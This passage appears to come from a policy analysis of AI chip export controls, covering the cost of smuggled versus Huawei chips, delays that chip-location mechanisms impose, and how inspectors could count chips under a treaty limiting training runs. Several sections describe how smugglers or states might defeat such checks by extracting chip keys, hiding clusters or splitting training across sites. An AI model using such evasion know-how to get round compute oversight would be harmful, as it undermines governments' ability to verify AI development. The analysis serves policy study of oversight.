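The gap will probably widen next year, but by less per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from 6.75 to about 17.5 times by 2027, and Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, gave the Senate Banking Committee almost the same figure. McGuire told ChinaTalk 26 times because he compared different chips. But each generation of Nvidia's chips costs more. If a Rubin chip costs $80,000, twice as much as a B300, and the Ascend 950 stays at $20,000, the gap per chip would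 grow 2.6-fold, while the gap per dollar would grow only 1.3-fold, from 3.4 to 4.4 times.

### When uncovered chips run out

In the model so far, the buyer can get as many uncovered chips as it can afford. Most real buyers can't, because Huawei can't meet demand even within China.

Suppose a developer has enough money to buy 100,000 H100e at the normal price. Uncovered chips cost only 1.2 times the normal price, but the developer can get just 20,000 H100e of them. It buys them all, which uses up the price of 24,000 normal H100e, and spends the rest on smuggled chips:

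- If smuggled chips cost twice the normal price, the rest buys 38,000 H100e, and the developer has 58,000 in total.
- If a mechanism raises the cost of smuggled chips to five times the normal price, the rest buys only 15,200 H100e, and the total is 35,200.

The mechanism cuts the developer's computing power by 39 per cent, even though the performance gap is far too small for it to have any effect if the supply of uncovered chips were unlimited. Uncovered chips are cheaper, but the developer has already bought all it can get, so the next chip must be smuggled and smugglers set its price. So a small performance gap doesn't by itself make mechanisms pointless.

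Huawei might not keep selling at 1.2 when its customers are paying smugglers 2. If it raised its price to match the smugglers', the developer would get 50,000 H100e before the mechanism. After the mechanism, the developer would pay Huawei five times the normal price for 20,000 H100e and have no money left for smuggled chips. Its computing power would fall by 60 per cent instead of 39, but Huawei's revenue from the sale would rise by 150 per cent. Beijing could stop this by fixing prices or by deciding who gets the chips.

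Whatever the price, no mechanism can reduce the developer's computing power below the 20,000 uncovered H100e. For a whole country, the minimum is what its own factories produce plus the chips it already has. National output therefore matters, even though it doesn't measure what one buyer pays. McGuire made a similar point about Huawei's giant systems: it doesn't matter how many chips fit in a rack "if you can't make that many racks".

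The limit affects some buyers more than others. Someone who wants a few hundred chips can probably find them, so the simple model fits. A commercial developer who wants 100,000 will run into the limit. A government can put its own project first in the queue. The chips for the six-month training run of 10²⁷ operations, which needs 160,000 H100e, would cost about $2.6 billion for Blackwells or $6.4 billion for Ascend 950DTs, at Epoch AI's assumed prices. A large state could easily afford the extra $4 billion or so. But it would need 320,000 of the 950DTs, as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, which would leave none for other customers.

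### From lost computing power to lost time

A buyer whose computing power grows every year will eventually reach the level it would have today without the controls. The delay in years is log(loss factor) / log(yearly growth factor), where the loss factor is the computing power the buyer would have today without the controls divided by the computing power it has.

The right growth rate depends on the buyer. The world's purchases of AI computing power have been growing by about 2.5 times a year, largely because companies spend more each year. A buyer whose budget never changes gains only from better chips. Del Sozzo et al. found that the arithmetic Nvidia's data-centre GPUs offer per dollar has grown by about 41 per cent a year, measured with 16-bit numbers and launch prices. This makes the delays much longer:

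| Loss factor | Delay if computing power grows 2.5 times a year | Delay if it grows 1.41 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 2 years |
| 4 | 18 months | 4 years |
| 10 | 30 months | Nearly 7 years |

Some of the delay would occur without the mechanism. With a gap of 4, smuggling chips at double the normal price delays the buyer by nine months. If a mechanism raises the cost of evasion to five times the normal price, the buyer switches to uncovered chips and the delay grows to 18 months, so the mechanism adds nine months. With a gap of 10 it adds 12 months, and with a gap of 1.2 it adds none.

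The shorter delays are the better guide for most Chinese developers because their budgets are growing. A nine-month delay is a modest gain if a government wants to keep a rival behind permanently, but it is worth more if the government has a specific use for the time, such as fixing security holes before others can build a model that finds them.

The delay stays the same only if the loss factor does. Suppose the gap doubles from 4 to 8 in a year, and evading the mechanisms would lose a buyer even more than a factor of 8. The computing power of a buyer on uncovered chips would grow only 1.25-fold while everyone else's grew 2.5-fold, so the buyer would take twelve months to make the progress others make in three. If Huawei instead closed half the gap, the buyer would recover nine months.

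These delays apply to reaching a given amount of computing power. Developers may reach a given capability sooner, because the computing power it requires keeps falling.

### A wide gap also rewards smuggling

The model treats *m* and *g* as independent, but a wider gap gives smugglers more reason to find ways around a mechanism. Buyers won't pay them more than the same computing power would cost from uncovered chips, so *g* is the highest price smugglers can charge.

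At $40,000 each, 10,000 B300s cost $400 million. If smugglers can deliver them for 1.25 times that, they spend $500 million. With a performance gap of 1.2, nobody would pay more than $480 million, so smuggling would lose money. With a gap of 4, buyers might pay up to $1.6 billion, for a profit of up to $1.1 billion. Some of that could pay for a laboratory to extract chips' secret keys.

An attack on the mechanism would also get cheaper per chip as smugglers used it more. If it cost $200 million to develop and worked on any chip of the same model, it would add $20,000 per chip, or half the normal price, when used on 10,000 chips, but only $2,000 when used on 100,000. A larger performance gap makes a mechanism more valuable, but it can also make breaking the mechanism worthwhile, so one that is secure enough at a gap of 2 may not be at a gap of 10. Designers could limit the damage by making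 each chip require its own attack, as some proposals for hardened chips do.

In 2023, Grunewald and Aird expected a wider gap to increase smuggling. They pointed out that American controls set fixed performance limits, so the world's best chips would pull further ahead of the ones China could buy legally. But they underestimated the trade. They estimated that Chinese actors attempting large-scale smuggling could get about 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000.

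Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, apparently because some buyers preferred the legal alternative. Epoch AI doesn't know whether the black market recovered after China restricted imports of the H20, which would have been a useful second test of whether legal supply reduces smuggling.

### What the model leaves out

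The most important omission is renting. If a Chinese developer can rent Nvidia chips abroad at 1.1 times the normal cost, it gets 91 per cent of the computing power it would get at the normal cost. Neither *m* nor *g* then matters, and a location mechanism alone would have no effect on the developer. With a gap of 4, a rule that stopped the renting would push the developer to smugglers and cut its computing power to 50 per cent. Adding the mechanism would cut it to 25 per cent. So the value of location checks against large developers depends on whether the November rule on remote access works.

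Legal sales of weaker chips have the same effect as renting. The B300 offers 2.57 times the performance per dollar of the H200, so a buyer who can get enough licensed H200s will never pay more than 2.57 times the normal cost. That limit rises to about 3.2 times if the seller passes on the 25 per cent fee that Washington charges on those sales. Nvidia has stopped supplying H200s to China. If it resumed, each licence would make a mechanism less effective against the company that received it.

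The model also assumes a stable price for legal buyers. CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, because growing demand has raised prices more than newer chips have lowered them. If legal buyers are also paying more than the manufacturer's price, a smuggled chip that sells for twice that price costs less than twice as much as a legal one. The true starting *m* would then be below 2, and a mechanism would have more room to raise it.

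Finally, the model covers only new purchases. A company that already owns 50,000 uncovered H100e and can afford 50,000 more at the normal price will lose less than the percentages above suggest. With a gap of 4, the mechanism would cut its new chips from 25,000 H100e to 12,500, but its total would fall by only 17 per cent, from 75,000 to 62,500. The existing chips would offset less of the loss as the company tried to expand.

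### How this compares with published estimates

The Institute for Progress modelled quantities instead of prices. In its forecast for 2026, with all exports to China banned, American companies would get 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese companies if nobody smuggled chips, and 11.7 times as much if smugglers took 4 per cent of American output. Ending smuggling would therefore divide China's new computing power by about 2.6. This matches the supply-limited version of the model with a perfect mechanism, since Chinese factories produce the same amount either way and buyers have no other source of chips.

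The Institute's forecast is out of date. It put the combined 2026 output of Chinese designers at the equivalent of about 630,000 H100s, but Epoch AI now expects 880,000 from Huawei alone, which implies about 1.1 million for the country if Huawei supplies 80 per cent. If smuggling would add about 1 million more, as the Institute estimated, a perfect mechanism would cut China's new computing power by only about half, delaying China by about nine months instead of nearly 13. The two sources measure H100 equivalents a little differently, so the comparison is rough.

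*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025. But it objects to comparing national totals at all, arguing that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough computing power. That is a strong objection to relying on the 25-fold gap in output. McGuire, who stresses that gap, accepted that China could "potentially" supply one real competitor in its own market if it put everything into a single company. For that company, the relevant figures are how much computing power it gets per dollar and its place in the queue for chips.

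Some analysts think the premium buyers pay is evidence that controls work. Feith told senators that China's major efforts to smuggle chips are a sign that the policy is "biting", and Sanders told The Cipher Brief that controls impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI development even at the present level of smuggling. The model supports them up to a point, since nobody would pay double if enough uncovered chips could do the same work for less. But the premium shows only what the buyer loses per dollar, not how much computing power the country as a whole has obtained.

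The strongest disagreement is about how long the gap will last. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) says Chinese chips could in time match American ones. If that happened, *g* would fall to about 1, and a determined buyer could avoid even a secure mechanism by switching chips, with almost no loss of performance. Del Sozzo et al. also doubt that a gap created by export controls will last. They cite Britain's attempt to keep textile machinery and the knowledge of how to build it from its rivals. The attempt failed long before Britain abolished the restrictions in the mid-nineteenth century.

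History is a weak guide to the timing, because a skilled mechanic could emigrate and rebuild a spinning machine, but no one person knows how to build an advanced lithography machine, and China's chipmakers have not been able to buy one. Del Sozzo et al. themselves cite a forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

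A mechanism could make the gap narrow faster, because every developer it pushes from smuggled Nvidia chips to Ascends will find faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them. If better software raised an Ascend cluster from 30 to 40 per cent of its peak speed, a fourfold gap would shrink to threefold, and the buyer would regain about four of the 18 months it had lost.

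## Whether the uncovered share is enough to do harm

If every chip in the world except the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate had carried a working mechanism, coverage at the end of 2025 would have been about 97 per cent. Epoch AI points out that the smuggled total is still comparable to the computing power that xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the time.

### How large and how concentrated an uncovered pool must be

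Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates how much computing power the best-supplied developers could use at the end of 2025, including rented chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic probably over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Those amounts were equal to about 8.5, 5 and a little over 3 per cent of the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold worldwide by then. If governance mechanisms had covered 95 per cent of that total, a single actor holding all the rest would have had about as much computing power as Anthropic.

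No single actor is known to hold anything close to that much. Most of the evidence on smuggling concerns sellers, and many of them are small. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, many of them handling dozens of chips a month, and a seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A buyer would need more than 500 orders of 300 H100s to assemble 160,000 H100e, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in six months. Some diversions were much larger, and the servers in the Supermicro case alone amounted to about 141,000 H100e. A customer that got most of them could already train a very large model, but the public evidence doesn't show who got them.

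A government could also pool chips that private companies bought separately. The largest sites show roughly how much computing power one organisation in China can bring together. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, when the world's largest site had 470,000. By the end of May the largest site, Meta's Prometheus, had 760,000, and the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Zhangbei could still do the run of 10²⁷ operations in a little over seven months if Alibaba used it for nothing else.

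The computing power needed to match a leader rises quickly. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. At that rate, it would have passed 660,000 in the spring of 2025, so a single owner of the whole smuggled stock would have been only about eight months behind OpenAI at the end of that year. If OpenAI's computing power quadruples again in 2026, the same 660,000 will be less than a tenth of it, and smugglers would have to quadruple their total too to keep the same ratio.

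The leaders' share of the world total may also grow. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In its illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent, their supply grows a third faster than the world's, and their share doubles in two and a half years. A leak of 3 per cent of the world's chips would then equal a much smaller fraction of a leading developer's supply than it does now.

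A secret project doesn't need to match a leader's total, though. OpenAI and Anthropic use much of their computing power to serve customers, while a secret project has no customers and could spend everything on experiments and training. With an uncovered pool half the size of a leader's, it might train a model just as large. But Epoch AI notes that the developers with the most chips don't necessarily have the best models, and a secret project would find it harder to recruit good researchers.

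### How much computing power different harms need

The table shows roughly what an uncovered actor would need for each of four things it might do. The figures are illustrative and are calculated either at 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed or from the memory a model takes up.

| Activity | Rough need | What partial coverage can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | 160,000 H100e for six months for the final run, and more for experiments | Delay it |
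| Running very many copies of a model | Thousands of H100e, rising with the number of copies | Reduce the number of copies |
| Adapting an openly released model | Dozens of H100e for hours or days | Almost nothing |
| Running one copy | A laptop for a small model, about 20 H100s for a very large one | Nothing |

A shortage of chips lengthens a training run, but no fixed minimum number of chips is needed to complete one. With too few, though, the model would be out of date before the run finished.

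Coverage has a more direct effect on running many copies of a model, since half as many chips run half as many copies. The harm from disinformation campaigns, mass cyberattacks and automated research depends partly on how much work the copies do. By Cunningham's estimate for DeepSeek, the equivalent of some 4,000 Nvidia chips can process 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day with a large model. That is enough for 60,000 to 100,000 automated agents if each reads and writes 50 million tokens a day. An actor could therefore run a large workforce of agents on less than 1 per cent of the smuggled stock. Coverage would have to be very tight to prevent that, although each chip it removed would still reduce the number of agents.

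Adapting an existing model takes much less computation. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 uses 48 billion parameters for each token. By the standard approximation, retraining a model of that size on a billion tokens of specialised text would take 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about three hours on 64 H100s. A hundred failed attempts would take less than two weeks. Heavier post-training, in which a model attempts difficult problems over and over, can take thousands of times as much computation. Coverage might slow that down, but it won't stop someone from removing a model's safeguards or teaching it a narrow skill.

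The number of chips needed to run a single copy of a very large model depends mainly on their memory. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each would fill about 20 H100s, a millionth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Some dangerous models could also need little computing power to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, or roughly three days on one H100. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses AlphaFold to show that tools for biological design may need very little computing power.

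The last two activities depend mainly on whether the actor can get a capable model's weights (its trained parameters). Anyone who obtains them, whether the developer published them or a thief stole them, can skip the training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that keeping a model's weights inside a few closely watched data centres may be the only chance to monitor how people use it. Security strong enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build, so they want developers to start early. Chip mechanisms contribute little to securing weights. A government worried about one copy of a model reaching the wrong hands should spend its effort on protecting the weights.

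### How quickly the requirement falls

The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that, for language models, it falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 160,000 H100e to train in six months today would take about 53,000 next year, 18,000 the year after and 2,000 in four years. The estimate dates from 2024, and the pace could have changed since. They also warn that it could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

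Chips also get cheaper, with the price of the same arithmetic falling by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If both rates hold, the cost of training to a fixed standard falls almost fourfold each year. Older cases roughly fit this rate. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

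Efficiency gains shorten the delays in the previous section, which left them out. The delay in reaching a given capability depends on the yearly growth in the buyer's computing power multiplied by the yearly gain in efficiency. If computing power grows 2.5-fold and efficiency threefold, the combined factor is 7.5. A buyer with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have is then 8 months late instead of 18, and a buyer with half is 4 months late instead of 9. A mechanism that cut a buyer's share from half to a quarter would therefore delay a given capability by about four more months.

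That may be too pessimistic about mechanisms, since uncovered actors may not get every improvement. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers have become secretive about their methods. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. If uncovered buyers got only a twofold gain a year, the 8-month delay would grow to about 10 months. But Chinese developers have found many efficient methods of their own and publish some of them.

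Whatever the exact rate, coverage can only delay access to a fixed capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the research organisation RAND, reaches the same conclusion about much stricter controls. It argues that preventing violations indefinitely at a fixed amount of computing power or a fixed level of capability is probably not viable, and that societies will eventually need defences.

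### Leaders gain from the same efficiency

Better algorithms help the best-supplied developers too. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance over time, and the performance effect is that everyone gets more performance for the same money. A large developer can therefore reach a new capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and then a hobbyist, but by the time the hobbyist reaches it, the large developer has more advanced capabilities. Large developers have also increased their spending faster than anyone else, which widens their lead.

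How much comfort this offers depends on whether the harm is relative or absolute. In a contest between two armies, or between attackers and defenders of computer networks, it matters which side has the better model. A slower rival stays behind even though its own models improve every year, and keeping it short of chips preserves the lead. But a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is still dangerous when better models exist elsewhere.

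Leaders can sometimes use their head start to defend against weaker models, for example by repairing software flaws. Even four months would help if companies installed the repairs promptly. This may not work in biology because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one designed. The head start also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, because followers keep approaching it while leaders can't go much higher.

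Belfield's central assumption in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) is that training runs will keep growing. He cites a projection that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030, on tens of millions of H100e. If a few per cent of chips leaked, they would not threaten a frontier of that size unless one actor controlled nearly all of them. He concedes that his case would be much weaker if scaling stopped paying off, or if better algorithms or distributed training let developers manage without huge sites. Continued growth would protect only the lead of the newest models, however, since a model that was at the frontier in 2026 will be much cheaper to copy in 2030.

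### Counting chips in an agreement between states

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs. Each would worry about a hidden project on chips it didn't know about. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the basic scheme for checking such a rule. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply chain to keep anyone from building up a large store of untracked chips.

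That last part is where coverage comes in. Inspectors could estimate the largest possible hidden stock as follows:

1. Count the chips that leave the factories.
2. Subtract the chips that owners have declared and whose location the inspectors can confirm.
3. Subtract the chips that inspectors have seen destroyed.

Some of the chips that can't be accounted for may be in a secret data centre. Location checks make it easy to account for chips that have a mechanism, so inspectors and intelligence agencies can concentrate on the rest. Old chips without a mechanism need inspectors or cameras instead, which Scher and Thiergart think governments could arrange immediately if they had access to the buildings that house them. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the buildings may be hard to find and several small ones can work together on the same training run.

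Baker and colleagues say a verifier must check four things: that developers describe their declared work truthfully, that this work meets the rules, that declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. The weakest check matters most, they explain, because a government that intends to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of getting caught. If meters in declared data centres catch 99 per cent of violations but inspectors would find a hidden cluster only 30 per cent of the time, the cheat faces a 30 per cent risk. This is the selection argument applied to states, and it implies that better mechanisms on covered chips are wasted once a hidden cluster is the easier route.

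### How large a hidden stock would defeat a limit

The answer depends on the limit. These figures use the same 40 per cent of peak speed, and compare the hidden stock with a world total of 50 million H100e, about the level in late 2026:

| Limit on a single training run | Hidden H100e needed to exceed it in six months | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,600 | 0.003% |
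| 10²⁶ operations | 16,000 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 160,000 | 0.3% |

A cheat willing to wait a year would need half as many. Inspectors who could account for 99 per cent of the world's chips would still be missing 500,000 H100e, enough for three simultaneous runs that each broke even the loosest of these limits. Smugglers have probably already moved four times the number needed for one such run. Present counts are far too imprecise to rule out a hidden cluster of 160,000 H100e. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 chips to 800,000, and the difference would be enough for such a cluster even if each chip did only a third of an H100's work. An agreement with China would therefore need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as mechanisms on American chips.

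Some of the missing chips would be broken or sitting in warehouses, and a cheat would have to gather the rest under one owner. So a gap in the count is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating. It is most useful when it is small enough for investigators to follow up each large loss.

Spreading the chips out would make them harder to find. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. If the split raised the cost by 30 per cent, they think a state determined to violate an agreement could easily afford it. Inspectors who looked only at sites with 100,000 chips would miss all 20. So far, this kind of training has been demonstrated only on much smaller models, but a rule meant to last several years has to allow for progress.

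The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, has drafted an agreement with a far lower reporting threshold. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would require reports on every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, but they would be monitored. The draft suggests that governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks, using sales records and interviews with technicians who know how to build data centres. It also suggests that consolidating chips gets harder as the permitted quantity shrinks.

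A threshold of 16 is strict enough for training. One such cluster can do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so a cheat would need to link 100 of them to do 10²⁵ in six months, and 10,000 to do 10²⁷. They would need even more in practice, because the connections between clusters would be slow. But 16 H100s have enough memory for one copy of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, so even this agreement would leave people free to run an openly released model without telling anyone. Baker and colleagues leave small uses out of their scheme, partly to limit government intrusion, and admit it isn't clear that a frontier model must run at large scale to be dangerous.

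An agreement that works also makes a hidden stock of chips more valuable. While everyone is racing, 20,000 hidden H100e fall further behind each year. If a treaty held all other developers' training runs to 10²⁷ operations, the owner of those chips could catch up through better algorithms without adding more. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after a little under two years the hidden chips could match the permitted models in six months of training. Researchers would probably make slower progress under a treaty, since they would have fewer large experiments to learn from, but the drafters would still have to lower the limit over time or track ever smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues mention that restricting chip manufacturing and the most expensive algorithmic experiments could also gain time, though they call it costly.

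The equipment for this is not ready. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are the least mature. Baker and colleagues doubt that security features in current AI chips would withstand attacks by a state. Replacing just 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues see more promise in separate devices that inspectors could attach to existing servers to sample traffic between chips or measure the chips' power use. Scher and Thiergart think adding secure processors to existing hardware would take one to three years.

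None of these devices can find a cluster whose owner never declared it, so finding one falls mostly to people. Whistleblowers, interviews and spying need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues think their success depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are. Larger sites are easier to find. A hidden site with 160,000 H100s would draw about 220 megawatts, more than Huawei's whole Horinger data centre, and would need builders, engineers and a power supply that many people knew about. A site with 1,600 would draw about 2 megawatts, and a few dozen people could run it.
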